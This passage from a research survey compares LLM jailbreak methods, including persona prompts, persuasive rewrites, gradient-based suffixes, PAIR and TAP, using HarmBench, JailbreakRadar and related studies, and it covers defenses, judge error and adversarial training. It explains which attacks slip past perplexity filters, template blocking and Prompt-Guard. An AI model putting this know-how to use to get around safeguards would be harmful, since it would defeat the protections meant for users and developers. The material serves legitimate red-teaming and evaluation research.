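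AutoDAN templates evolved on Llama 2 also worked on 73% of requests against GPT-3.5, while GCG's suffixes worked on 15%. The hand-written DAN template worked on only 4%, but it was probably weaker than most hand-written templates. Shen and colleagues tested the same March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and their average template succeeded on 52% of questions about illegal activity. The two studies used different requests and judges, but a stronger hand-written template would probably have narrowed AutoDAN's lead.

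### Persuasion without a role

Persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP) are also readable, but they give the model reasons to comply instead of a role to play. A customer might tell a bakery's chatbot that a food-safety expert recommends publishing all recipes. In some of these prompts, the attacker lies about who they are, such as by claiming a profession, but the model still answers as itself.

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) listed 40 persuasion techniques from social science and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite a harmful request using any of them. In a first test against GPT-3.5, logical appeals and endorsements by authorities were among the most effective, while threats generally did badly.

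The rewriting model was trained on 230 successful prompts and tested on 50 requests from AdvBench. For each request, the model tried one technique after another until a GPT-4 judge gave an answer the highest harmfulness score. Within three passes through the techniques, PAP succeeded on 68% of requests against Llama 2 7B Chat, 86% against GPT-3.5 and 88% against GPT-4, but on none against Claude 1 or Claude 2. GBDA succeeded on no requests against any of the five models, even with eight trials.

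PAP's success rates are best-of-many results, because three passes allow up to 120 prompts per request and the same judge both ended the search and counted the successes. GBDA's zero success rate on Llama 2 agrees with the result Zou and colleagues reported earlier.

### Personas on later models

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, evolved general personas that an attacker can combine with any request or with another attack. They started from 35 descriptions of characters in novels and films, with names and background removed. A language model blended and rewrote them for 40 rounds, and the search kept the personas that led to the fewest refusals on 200 harmful prompts.

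They placed the best persona in the system prompt and tested it on other requests, with one answer per request. The table shows the AdvBench results in percent, as scored by a refusal classifier and by GPT-4o-mini as a judge of harm. The persona for Llama 3.1 came from the search on GPT-4o-mini, and the other two models each had their own.

| Target | Measure | Direct request | Persona | PAP | Persona and PAP |
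|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Refusals | 99.2 | 0.8 | 57.7 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | Harmful answers | 3.7 | 4.4 | 54.6 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Refusals | 98.7 | 1.3 | 59.8 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Harmful answers | 4.8 | 5.0 | 48.1 | 68.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals | 99.6 | 87.5 | 61.7 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful answers | 4.6 | 5.6 | 49.3 | 80.5 |

On GPT-4o, the persona removed nearly all refusals but hardly increased harmful answers. The model usually stayed in character and avoided the question. A judge that checked only for refusals would have scored this persona at 99%. The search had the same weakness. It selected personas by refusal rate, so an evasive answer counted in a persona's favor as much as a harmful one.

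Adding the persona to PAP raised the rate of harmful answers by 17 to 31 percentage points on these three models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the persona weakens the refusal mechanism and makes the model more vulnerable to the other attack. But on a second set of requests, adding the persona to GPTFuzzer, an attack that mutates templates, lowered the rate on GPT-4o from 43.1% to 40.7%.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates may not apply to the leading models of 2026. Researchers still use simple role play to test weaker models. *Objective Matters* (2026) uses DAN and a role-play prompt, among other low-effort attacks, to measure how different kinds of fine-tuning affect the safety of Llama 3.1 8B.

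### Differences from PEZ and GBDA

Attacks that use roles or persuasion differ from PEZ and GBDA mainly in what the attacker needs and what the prompt looks like.

| Attack | Prompt | What the attacker needs from the target | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ and GBDA | Usually gibberish | Weights | Hundreds of gradient steps per run |
| Shared template | Readable | Text answers | Almost none once someone has written it |
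| Persona modulation | Readable | Text answers | Under $3 for 45 answers |
| AutoDAN | Readable | Token probabilities | About 12 minutes on an A100 per request |
| PAP | Readable | Text answers | Up to 40 prompts per pass |

A developer can block much of the gibberish with a filter that rejects high-perplexity prompts. Liu and colleagues found that such a filter greatly weakened GCG but did not affect AutoDAN. The same filter should stop most PEZ prompts, and GBDA prompts too unless the attacker includes a fluency term.

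Blocking a shared template is also easy if its wording stays the same. Shen and colleagues found that the average template's success rate fell from 67.1% on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to 10.3% on the November version. The November version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the request included a blocked template, so OpenAI had probably added a safeguard that recognized the templates themselves.

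Small changes in wording got around much of this protection. Adding typos to 10% of the words raised the best template's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Persona modulation and PAP write new text for each request, so there is no fixed wording to block. A developer could train the model to refuse role play more broadly, but Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak templates closely resemble ordinary prompts for games and stories. Such training can make a model refuse harmless questions, as Claude v1.3 did in one case.

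## How the attacks compare on the same harmful requests

Most published success rates come from papers that introduce an attack and compare it with a few others. Mazeika and colleagues looked at ten such papers and found at least nine different ways of testing, so rates from different papers can't be compared directly. They built HarmBench to run many attacks on the same requests with the same judge. HarmBench is partly out of date, because nearly all of its target models are from 2023, but it tests PEZ and GBDA alongside few-shot attacks and hand-written templates, which the later comparisons don't.

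### How HarmBench works

HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviors. The 200 "standard" behaviors are plain requests, and 100 "contextual" ones come with a text that the request refers to. Another 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 110 include an image. Mazeika and colleagues based the behaviors on the usage policies of four AI companies and removed requests that many people would make for innocent reasons. In a small test, one of them searched Google and found answers for half of 20 behaviors from AdvBench, the collection used to test GCG, but for none of 20 contextual behaviors.

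The 2024 study covered 18 attack methods and 33 models, 29 of which take only text. Each attack generates test cases, and the target model answers each one with 512 tokens, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The judge then decides whether the answer shows the behavior.

The fixed length matters because many earlier papers searched answers for refusal phrases, and each used its own answer length. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the length could move the ASR by up to 30%. This is probably because a short answer can end before the model refuses.

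Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 13B to judge everything except copyrighted text. Its labels matched human labels on 93.2% of about 600 answers. On the same answers, the match rate was 88.4% for GPT-4 with the instructions used in PAIR, 69.9% for a search for refusal phrases, and 64.3% for the judge that Shen and colleagues had used to test jailbreak templates.

The 93.2% is probably a little high, because Mazeika and colleagues adjusted GPT-4's instructions until it did well on these same answers, then trained their judge to imitate GPT-4. They also tested the judges on unusual cases, which is a fairer test. On answers that began with a refusal but then complied, their judge was right 96% of the time and the phrase search 45%. The judge evidently makes few mistakes on plain refusals, since direct requests to Llama 2 7B scored exactly 0% on the standard behaviors.

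### Scores on the standard and contextual behaviors

Mazeika and colleagues report PEZ and GBDA results for only 19 of the models. Both attacks need the model's weights, which rules out the closed models, and the paper gives no results for either attack on two of the open models, Qwen 72B and Mixtral 8x7B. The table compares the averages printed in the paper with averages over those 19 models. Most of the figures in the last two columns aren't in the paper and were calculated by averaging its results for individual models. All figures except the number of models are success rates in percent.

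| Attack | Printed average, standard | Models in that average | Same 19 models, standard | Same 19 models, contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 13.9 | 29 | 16.6 | 37.1 |
| Direct request | 23.9 | 29 | 29.6 | 52.8 |
| Zero-Shot | 25.4 | 29 | 32.1 | 49.1 |
| PEZ | 32.2 | 19 | 32.2 | 47.6 |
| GBDA | 34.0 | 19 | 34.0 | 47.1 |
| UAT | 35.7 | 19 | 35.7 | 48.0 |
| Human templates | 31.9 | 29 | 40.8 | 50.7 |
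| Stochastic Few-Shot | 44.3 | 21 | 44.6 | 55.8 |
| PAIR | 47.5 | 29 | 54.2 | 68.2 |
| AutoPrompt | 54.9 | 19 | 54.9 | 60.3 |
| TAP | 55.3 | 29 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
| GCG | 69.1 | 19 | 69.1 | 74.8 |
| AutoDAN | 68.3 | 21 | 69.2 | 66.9 |

The printed averages are misleading because they cover different sets of models. On the 19 models tested with both attacks, human templates lead GBDA by almost seven points. GBDA has the higher printed average, 34.0% to 31.9%, because the templates' average includes ten more models, among them the GPT and Claude models, most of which resisted the templates well. PEZ's lead over direct requests also shrinks, from 8.3 points to 2.6, when both averages cover the same models.

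PEZ's average gain of 2.6 points over direct requests is no evidence that PEZ works. PEZ did better than direct requests on seven of the 19 models, worse on ten and the same on two, and the standard error of its average gain, calculated from the spread between models, is also 2.6 points. GBDA's average gain is 4.4 points, with a standard error of 3.0. These standard errors are probably too small, because several of the models come from the same family and tend to behave alike.

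On contextual behaviors, PEZ and GBDA scored more than five points below direct requests, and UAT, human templates and Zero-Shot also scored lower. The models already answered more than half of these requests without an attack, so there were fewer refusals to overcome and an attack was more likely to disrupt an answer the model would have given. A string of gibberish after a long text may distract the model.

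The paper wrongly gives GCG's average on the copyright behaviors as 50.7%, although GCG didn't exceed 10% on any model. The correct average of the 19 entries is 4.6%. Scores for copyrighted text are low partly because the judge counts an answer as a success only if it reproduces the text, whereas for any other behavior it also counts a model's failed attempt.

### Versions, attempts and compute

HarmBench uses the same requests and judge for every attack, but it doesn't hold everything else constant. Mazeika and colleagues adapted PEZ, GBDA, UAT and AutoPrompt using insights from GCG, so the scores apply to these adapted versions. A better-tuned GBDA might score higher, as it did when Geisler and colleagues searched 256 configurations on Vicuna. To save money, Mazeika and colleagues also replaced the closed models that some attacks rely on with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, and they acknowledge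 that this can weaken the attacks.

The number of attempts also differs. In HarmBench, PEZ scored 0.1% on one model. With one test case for each of the 200 behaviors, that would be a fifth of a behavior, so the score must be an average over at least five test cases per behavior. Zou and colleagues counted only the best of 16 PEZ prompts, which favors the attack. But on Llama 2 7B, the HarmBench average rounds to 0.0%, so extra attempts would have barely raised the score there.

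PAP's success rate can depend heavily on how attempts are counted. Zeng and colleagues reported 68% on Llama 2 7B, counting the best of up to 120 prompts. HarmBench tried five persuasion techniques, scored every prompt separately, and used a version without the specially trained rewriting model. PAP then scored 0.7% on the same model and did worse than direct requests on average. A persuasive rewrite can also drift from the original behavior, and the judge then marks the answer as a failure even if the model complied.

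HarmBench also doesn't give the attacks equal compute. GCG uses much more than the templates, so its lead over them shows what an attacker can gain from extra compute, not that GCG uses compute more efficiently.

### How defenses change the order

A red-teamer testing a deployed system has to get past its filters as well as the model. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models, then added eight external defenses. It used the 160 questions that Chouldechova and colleagues later criticized as too mild. Direct requests succeeded 42% of the time overall, ranging from 3% for questions about illegal activities to 94% for questions about using AI without disclosing it.

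The attacks helped only on requests that the models tended to refuse. Averaged over all 17 attacks, the success rate rose from 3% to 42% for illegal activities but fell from 94% to 67% for undisclosed AI use. An attack's overall average in this study therefore combines gains on some requests with losses on others.

Chu and colleagues also averaged over different sets of models, since AutoDAN and GCG ran only on the five smaller open models. The table adds an average over these five, calculated from their individual results. The defended figures cover all the models each attack ran on. All figures are percentages. AIM is a widely shared role-play template, LAA improves a hand-written template by random search, and DrAttack disguises the request with harmless-looking synonyms.

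| Attack | Same five models, no defense | All models tested, no defense | Perplexity filter | Prompt-Guard | All eight defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 40 | 42 | – | – | – |
| AIM | 41 | 62 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| LAA | 85 | 87 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| GCG | 57 | 57 | 9 | 12 | 2 |
| PAIR | 53 | 64 | 64 | 56 | 16 |
| TAP | 57 | 65 | 65 | 59 | 19 |
| DrAttack | 52 | 63 | 63 | 57 | 36 |

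LAA had the highest success rate with no defense, but its rate fell to zero with Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that detects jailbreak prompts. The rates for AIM and AutoDAN also fell to zero. All three attacks start from known templates, and Chu and colleagues think the resulting prompts are too similar to one another to escape detection. The perplexity filter stopped most GCG suffixes but none of the readable prompts. PAIR, TAP and DrAttack write more varied text, and both defenses reduced their success rates much less.

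But the attackers didn't try to get around the defenses. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fair test of a defense needs attacks designed for it, and that prompts optimized on an undefended model give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. LAA's 0% therefore means Prompt-Guard detects the usual version of LAA. An attacker who could query Prompt-Guard might well find a template it misses. Using all eight defenses together could also block many harmless messages, which an attack success rate doesn't measure.

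### No shared test of persona modulation

None of these comparisons includes persona modulation, Shah and colleagues' method in which GPT-4 writes the personas. Mazeika and colleagues left it out of HarmBench because it starts from a broad category such as disinformation and has GPT-4 write the question, while HarmBench specifies exactly what the model has to produce. *JailbreakRadar* doesn't include it either. *JailbreakBench* takes some of its topics from Shah and colleagues, but its collection of attack prompts covers PAIR, GCG, public templates and LAA.

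The closest substitutes for persona modulation in HarmBench are human templates and AutoDAN, but neither is very close, because persona modulation writes new text for each topic and gets no feedback from the target. Its prompts don't share a common text, so they would probably get past Prompt-Guard more often than AIM does, but these studies can't confirm that.

The 42% that Shah and colleagues measured on GPT-4 also can't be compared with the figures in the HarmBench table, because many of their questions were mild. A shared test seems feasible, because a red-teamer could keep HarmBench's requests and use GPT-4 only to choose the persona and write the prompt. Until someone runs such a test, there is no sound basis for ranking persona modulation against PEZ, GBDA or few-shot attacks.

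### How large a difference has to be

Even on a shared test, small differences may be noise. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that common collections have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some papers test as few as 40. They recommend reporting a confidence interval. If s of n prompts succeed, the 95% interval runs from

the 2.5% quantile of Beta(s, n − s + 1) to the 97.5% quantile of Beta(s + 1, n − s)

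Beta is a probability distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1, and most statistics software can compute its quantiles. If an attack succeeds on 50 of 100 prompts, the interval runs from 39.8% to 60.2%. If the true rate were 39.8%, the attack would get 50 or more successes in only 2.5% of such tests, and if it were 60.2%, it would get 50 or fewer in only 2.5%. At the same 50% success rate, the interval is 34% to 66% with 40 prompts and 43% to 57% with 200.

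An attack that succeeds on 60 of 100 prompts therefore isn't clearly better than one that succeeds on 50. But if both attacks were tested on the same prompts, readers can compare them on the prompts where only one succeeded. Suppose the first attack succeeded on all 50 prompts that the second broke, plus ten more. If the attacks were equally good, the chance that all ten differences would favor the same attack is 0.2%. Now suppose 35 prompts worked only for the first attack and 25 only for the second. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The success rates are 60% and 50% in both cases, so readers need the results for individual prompts to tell the cases apart.

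These intervals account only for the random choice of prompts. Small details of the code can matter as much. Llama 2 begins its answers with an invisible space token, and Beyer and colleagues found that after 250 steps, GCG had succeeded on 91% of requests when the code handled this token correctly and 63% when it didn't, counting a request as a success if the suffix from any step worked. On Llama 3.1 8B with a system prompt, the rate varied from 71% to 85% across reasonable choices of chat format, token filter and numerical precision.

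Beyer and colleagues also found that HarmBench's code often fails to remove special tokens and other sequences that no user could type. This may have raised the scores of attacks that optimize tokens, but it can't explain why PEZ and GBDA scored so low.

Judges are another source of error. Beyer and colleagues scored more than five million answers with both HarmBench's judge and the judge from StrongREJECT, another benchmark. The measured success rates differed between the judges by up to 25 points for particular attacks and 24 for particular models. If a judge is biased toward one attack's style of answer, testing more prompts won't correct the bias. Beyer and colleagues suggest using several judges and checking about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defense.

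Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a judge's false positives. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of refusals as successes. If the target always refuses, an attack that submits a single prompt has a 2% chance of being counted as a success, while one that can try 60 times has a 70% chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁰). The 70% figure would be lower if the judge made the same decision about similar refusals, but the error could still be large.

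Publishing the prompts and answers makes such errors easier to find. Chao and colleagues publish both in *JailbreakBench*, so anyone can rescore the answers with a better judge. They also report how many queries each attack used. They pair each of their 100 harmful behaviors with a harmless one on the same topic, to catch defenses that get a low attack success rate by refusing too much.

### Comparisons at equal compute

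Running every attack for the same number of steps doesn't make a comparison fair, because a step of GCG takes far more work than a step of PEZ. *Claudini* instead gave each method 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. It estimated the cost of processing t tokens with a model of N parameters as

forward run = 2Nt, backward run = 4Nt

For a 7-billion-parameter model and a total of 100 tokens, a forward pass takes 1.4 × 10¹² FLOPs, so the budget allows about 71,000 forward passes. A GCG step with 512 tests takes as much compute as 515 forward passes, which allows about 139 steps. A PEZ step takes as much as three, which allows about 24,000 steps. With equal compute, PEZ could make 48 runs of 500 steps, three times as many as Zou and colleagues gave it, while GCG couldn't finish a single run of that length.

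Extra steps help only if the search can use them. GBDA's steps also take little compute, but it was among the relaxed methods that failed to beat I-GCG in *Claudini*. However, the paper's main comparison measured how well each method could make a model output random tokens. *Claudini* also removed features such as judges and specially chosen starting text to make the methods comparable. This allows a fair ranking of search algorithms, but attacks that owe their success to those features lose their advantage. PAIR, TAP and persona attacks don't fit such a test.

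Counting only runs of the target can also be misleading. Beyer and colleagues estimate that PAIR needs up to 60,000 forward runs per request, since the target and the attacker model each write up to 60 texts of 500 tokens. GCG needs 256,000. But a model writing text can reuse its earlier calculations and process one new token at a time, while each GCG test must process at least the suffix and the target string. These counts therefore overstate PAIR's computation relative to GCG's, unless PAIR's attacker model is much larger than the target.

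*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes adding up the FLOPs used by the target's forward and backward passes, the attacker model and the judge. Unlike running time, this total doesn't depend on the type of processor or on how many requests it handles at once. It would put GCG and PAIR on one scale, but an attacker who can send only a few messages before being blocked would care more about the number of queries.

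Equal compute also doesn't make results comparable if the same name refers to different methods in different papers. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) still includes GBDA among its baselines, alongside GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP. It describes GBDA as using projected gradient descent, but the 2021 method used Adam and Gumbel noise and had no projection step. The description may be imprecise, but if the code matches it, the baseline is closer to the PGD attack of Geisler and colleagues than to GBDA.

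### Which rankings hold up

GCG's lead over PEZ and GBDA is the best-supported result. GCG scored higher than PEZ on 18 of the 19 models in HarmBench, and the exception was R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. The average lead of 37 points is larger than any difference that Beyer and colleagues attributed to the judge. Zou and colleagues found the same order with other requests. However, GCG used more compute, and no one has yet compared these methods on harmful requests with equal compute and careful tuning of each.

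AutoPrompt ranks fairly clearly between GCG and the two weaker attacks, PEZ and GBDA. GCG did at least as well as AutoPrompt on all 19 models, and AutoPrompt led PEZ by almost 23 points on average. It is unclear whether PEZ or GBDA is better. GBDA led by 1.9 points in HarmBench, with a standard error of 1.3, but PEZ did better on Vicuna when Zou and colleagues optimized a separate suffix for each request.

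Few-shot attacks do better when they use the target's responses. Stochastic Few-Shot beat Zero-Shot on 16 of the 19 models in HarmBench. The evidence that TAP beats PAIR is weaker, because TAP led on 17 of those 19 models but on only four of nine in *JailbreakRadar*.

GCG, AutoDAN and TAP rank differently across benchmarks. In HarmBench, GCG and AutoDAN tied, with TAP about five points behind. On the five open models in *JailbreakRadar*, GCG and TAP tied, with AutoDAN 13 points ahead. The results differ most for AutoDAN on Llama 2 7B, where its success rate was 0.5% on HarmBench's standard behaviors and 58% in *JailbreakRadar*. Part of this gap comes from *JailbreakRadar*'s milder questions, since direct requests with no attack succeeded 31% of the time there. Different system prompts may explain some of the rest, because Liu and colleagues found that a strong one made AutoDAN much less effective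 on Llama 2.

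## How success depends on the target model

The choice of target can matter more than the choice of attack. On HarmBench's 200 standard behaviors, PEZ succeeded on 0.0% against Llama 2 7B Chat and 79.6% against Zephyr 7B, a model of the same size. Zephyr's developers fine-tuned it to be helpful but did not train it to avoid harmful answers. Direct requests to Zephyr succeeded 83.0% of the time, slightly more often than PEZ.

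The table gives the success rates, in percent, that Mazeika and colleagues report on the standard behaviors for the 19 models they attacked with PEZ and GBDA. The models are ordered by how often direct requests succeeded. R2D2 is a model they trained to resist GCG, and the others are open chat models from 2023.

| Target | Direct request | PEZ | GBDA | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.5 |
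| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 28.0 |
| R2D2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 7.0 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 14B Chat | 9.5 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 83.5 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 12.5 | 26.0 | 24.1 | 87.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 13.5 | 9.8 | 7.4 | 87.0 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 14.0 | 37.6 | 33.6 | 80.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5 | 18.2 | 16.3 | 90.0 |
| Koala 13B | 29.5 | 61.9 | 71.7 | 83.0 |
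| Orca 2 7B | 41.0 | 45.1 | 40.9 | 56.0 |
| Orca 2 13B | 44.0 | 34.9 | 32.2 | 58.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0 | 57.0 | 61.7 | 88.0 |
| Koala 7B | 49.5 | 61.2 | 73.4 | 82.5 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 50.5 | 42.7 | 54.0 | 85.5 |
| Starling 7B | 65.0 | 56.7 | 71.7 | 89.0 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 74.0 | 64.9 | 63.0 | 75.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0 | 79.6 | 80.0 | 90.5 |

### PEZ and GBDA track direct requests

Across the 19 models, the success rate of direct requests has a correlation of 0.91 with that of PEZ, 0.89 with GBDA and 0.51 with GCG, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. (These coefficients were calculated from the table and don't appear in the paper.) GCG's 0.51 comes entirely from the three Llama 2 models and R2D2, which resist both direct requests and GCG better than the rest. Without those four, the correlation is still 0.86 for PEZ and 0.84 for GBDA, but it is −0.04 for GCG, so the success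 rate of direct requests doesn't predict GCG's success on the other 15 models. For example, GCG succeeded 79.5% of the time on Qwen 7B, which refused 93% of direct requests, and less often on Orca 2 7B, which answered many more of them.

PEZ's success rates across models correlate highly with those of direct requests, and PEZ added only 2.6 points on average (GBDA added 4.4). Together, these results suggest that PEZ mostly measures how willing a model already was to comply. The correlation alone wouldn't show that PEZ achieves little, because an attack that added exactly ten points to every model's rate would correlate perfectly with direct requests.

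There are exceptions, such as Baichuan 2 7B, where PEZ raised the success rate from 14.0% to 37.6%, and Koala 13B, where PEZ raised it from 29.5% to 61.9% and GBDA did better still. These gains are too large to be due to chance, but they may not come from the optimization. UAT reached 75.5% on Koala 13B, although HarmBench's version of UAT updates each token only once. Koala's refusals may be so fragile that almost any odd text disrupts them. A suffix of random tokens would be a good test, but HarmBench doesn't include one.

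PEZ lowered the success rate by about nine percentage points on SOLAR 10.7B and Orca 2 13B. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026), which evolves suffixes with a genetic algorithm instead of gradients, found the same pattern on two newer, smaller models. Qwen2.5-3B already complied with many direct requests, and short suffixes often made it slightly less likely to comply. Llama 3.2 3B refused far more of them, and the suffixes raised its success rate, though it stayed below 20%.

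Unoptimized text can also work surprisingly well. In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had GPT-2 continue each harmful request with up to 30 tokens and sent the result to the target. On average across six target models, one attempt succeeded on 33% of AdvBench requests, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded on 79%. A fair baseline for PEZ would therefore include both direct requests and unoptimized suffixes with the same number of attempts.

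Beetham and colleagues also propose a way to estimate how vulnerable a model is, which they call Safety-Net. It measures the gap between two models' average scores for harmfulness. One is trained purely to be harmful, and the other starts from the safe model and is then pushed toward harm. A small gap means that safety training offers little protection. They prove that the gap can't exceed

max(R_unsafe − R_safe) − min(R_unsafe − R_safe)

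where the maximum and minimum run over all possible answers, and the two Rs are the rewards for harmful and safe answers. Suppose a bakery's model can refuse, give a hint or reveal the recipe. If the safe rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0 and the unsafe rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, the differences are −1, 0 and 1, so the limit is 2. But this is only an upper limit, and the actual gap could still be close to zero. Beetham and colleagues report that Safety-Net correlates with measured success rates, in an experiment they describe as a proof of concept.

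### Model family and size

Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within model families, but large differences between families. They conclude that training data and methods matter far more than size. GCG's success rate on Llama 2, for example, was 34.5% with 7 billion parameters, 28.0% with 13 billion and 36.0% with 70 billion. In the other families with two sizes in the table, its success rates differed by at most 6.5 points.

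The best evidence that fine-tuning affects attack success comes from Vicuna 7B, Orca 2 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, which are all fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained Llama 2 model. GCG succeeded 90.0% of the time on Vicuna, 56.0% on Orca 2 and 34.5% on Llama 2 Chat. Meta had put Llama 2 Chat through several rounds of manual red-teaming, while Orca 2's fine-tuning did not explicitly address safety. Vicuna refused more direct requests than Orca 2 but was much easier to break with GCG, so training a model to refuse direct requests doesn't necessarily make it resist optimized attacks.

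Success rates varied more within a model family for some other attacks. AutoPrompt succeeded less often on the larger Vicuna model (75.5% on 7B and 47.0% on 13B), but UAT succeeded more often on the larger Baichuan 2 model (30.5% on 7B and 66.0% on 13B), so these results aren't evidence that larger models are more robust. But most of these families have only two sizes in HarmBench, one about twice as large as the other, so a gradual trend would be hard to detect.

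*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested a much wider range of model sizes, from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters in the Pythia family and from 0.5 to 14 billion in Qwen2.5. Most of the targets were classifiers without safety training. Larger targets were often, but not consistently, harder to attack with GCG. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% against the largest. On spam detection, however, it did better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

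The trend was clearer for the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had undergone safety training. Howe and colleagues asked each model harmful questions, then used GCG to attack it on the ones it refused. Each larger model was more robust than the last. They think larger models learn more from the same amount of safety training. This doesn't contradict HarmBench, because a trend visible over a 28-fold range of sizes could easily be hidden by noise over a twofold range.

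*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li et al., 2025) also concludes that larger models are harder to attack with GCG, but its evidence is weaker. On AdvBench, GCG succeeded 62.6% of the time on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama 3.2 1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The models come from three developers, and GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so differences other than size could explain the result.

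The search was also short, testing 100 suffixes in each of 200 steps, or 20,000 in total, compared with 256,000 in the original GCG experiments. A longer search might break GPT-OSS-20B more often. Success on that model was higher, at 12.3%, for harmful coding requests, which Tan and colleagues think are harder for it to detect.

### More capable targets

Size is only a rough guide to what a model can do. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) compared attacker and target models by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo, which spreads a request over several turns. Because many models refuse to help with red-teaming, they first fine-tuned the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals. They counted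 the best of up to 25 attempts on each of 50 HarmBench behaviors.

Attacks usually worked when the attacker model was at least as capable as the target, but success fell sharply when the target was more capable. Panfilov and colleagues described this drop by converting the capability scores and success rates to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fitting a straight line for each target.

Suppose the line for a target is

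log-odds of success = 1 + 2 × (attacker's log-odds − target's log-odds)

If both models score 62%, the difference is zero and the predicted success rate is 73%. If another target with the same slope and intercept scores 80%, the difference is −0.90 and the predicted rate drops to 31%. The slope and intercept here are invented, and real targets have different ones.

Llama 3 8B and the three sizes of Llama 2 were much more robust than their capabilities would predict. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety tuning. Llama 2 is the usual hard target in tests of PEZ, GBDA and GCG, and results on it may be a poor guide to other models of similar ability.

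The experiment can't fully separate capability from safety training, since newer models tend to have more of both. We also can't infer from it how PEZ or GBDA would do against more capable targets, because neither method uses an attacker model.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents (models that can use tools) to break their rules. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition, and the UK and US government AI safety institutes coordinated the judging. Among the 22 leading models used for the agents, more capable ones tended to be slightly more robust, with many exceptions. GPT-4.5, which the paper describes as ten times the size of GPT-4o, was not correspondingly harder to attack.

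Related models in the competition also shared weaknesses, so an attack on one often worked on another from the same developer. When the organizers replayed selected successful attacks, most models broke the rules for nearly every behavior within 10 to 100 attempts. A low success rate per attempt may therefore offer little protection against someone who can keep trying.

*AgentCanary* (2026), a later test of twelve models acting as agents, similarly found that greater size helped but was not enough, and that differences in post-training had a large effect. Both studies support HarmBench's finding that training matters more than size, but they tested agents against attacks quite unlike PEZ, so they don't show which models PEZ could break.

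### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and developers can let it use more computation for them. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that more reasoning made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack in many of its tests, but not all. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found similar gains in smaller open models such as Qwen3.

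But those gains depend on keeping the intermediate steps hidden. When Wu and colleagues assumed that an attacker could see these steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Presumably this is because a model may write something harmful while working out that it should refuse, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to do so. Anyone who downloads an open model can read all its reasoning, and open models are also the ones on which an attacker can run PEZ or GBDA.

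Extra reasoning helps some models more than others. In the agent competition, it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and had almost no effect on o3-mini. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which mostly tested small models that accept images, argues that more computation helps if a model's training has already taught it to apply its safety rules under attack. If that is right, extra reasoning couldn't replace good safety training.

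Reasoning also complicates GCG, PEZ, GBDA and other attacks that use a target string. The model may write hundreds of tokens before its answer, so the attacker must choose whether to target the start of the reasoning or the start of the answer.

### Adversarial training with R2D2

Mazeika and colleagues created R2D2, short for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, by training a model against GCG attacks as it changed. Training on a fixed set of attacks has an obvious weakness, because the model can learn to resist those prompts while new ones still work. Running GCG from scratch after every update would avoid this but take far too long. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and continues improving them instead. Each training step has four parts:

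1. Draw eight prompts from the pool, each with its target string.
2. Improve each prompt with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. Compute the losses described below on the improved prompts and on some ordinary conversations.
4. Adjust the model's weights to lower the total loss.

After every 50 training steps, R2D2 resets a random 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied. For a prompt x with target string t, two of the losses are

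L_away = −log(1 − p(t | x))

L_toward = −log p(refusal | x)

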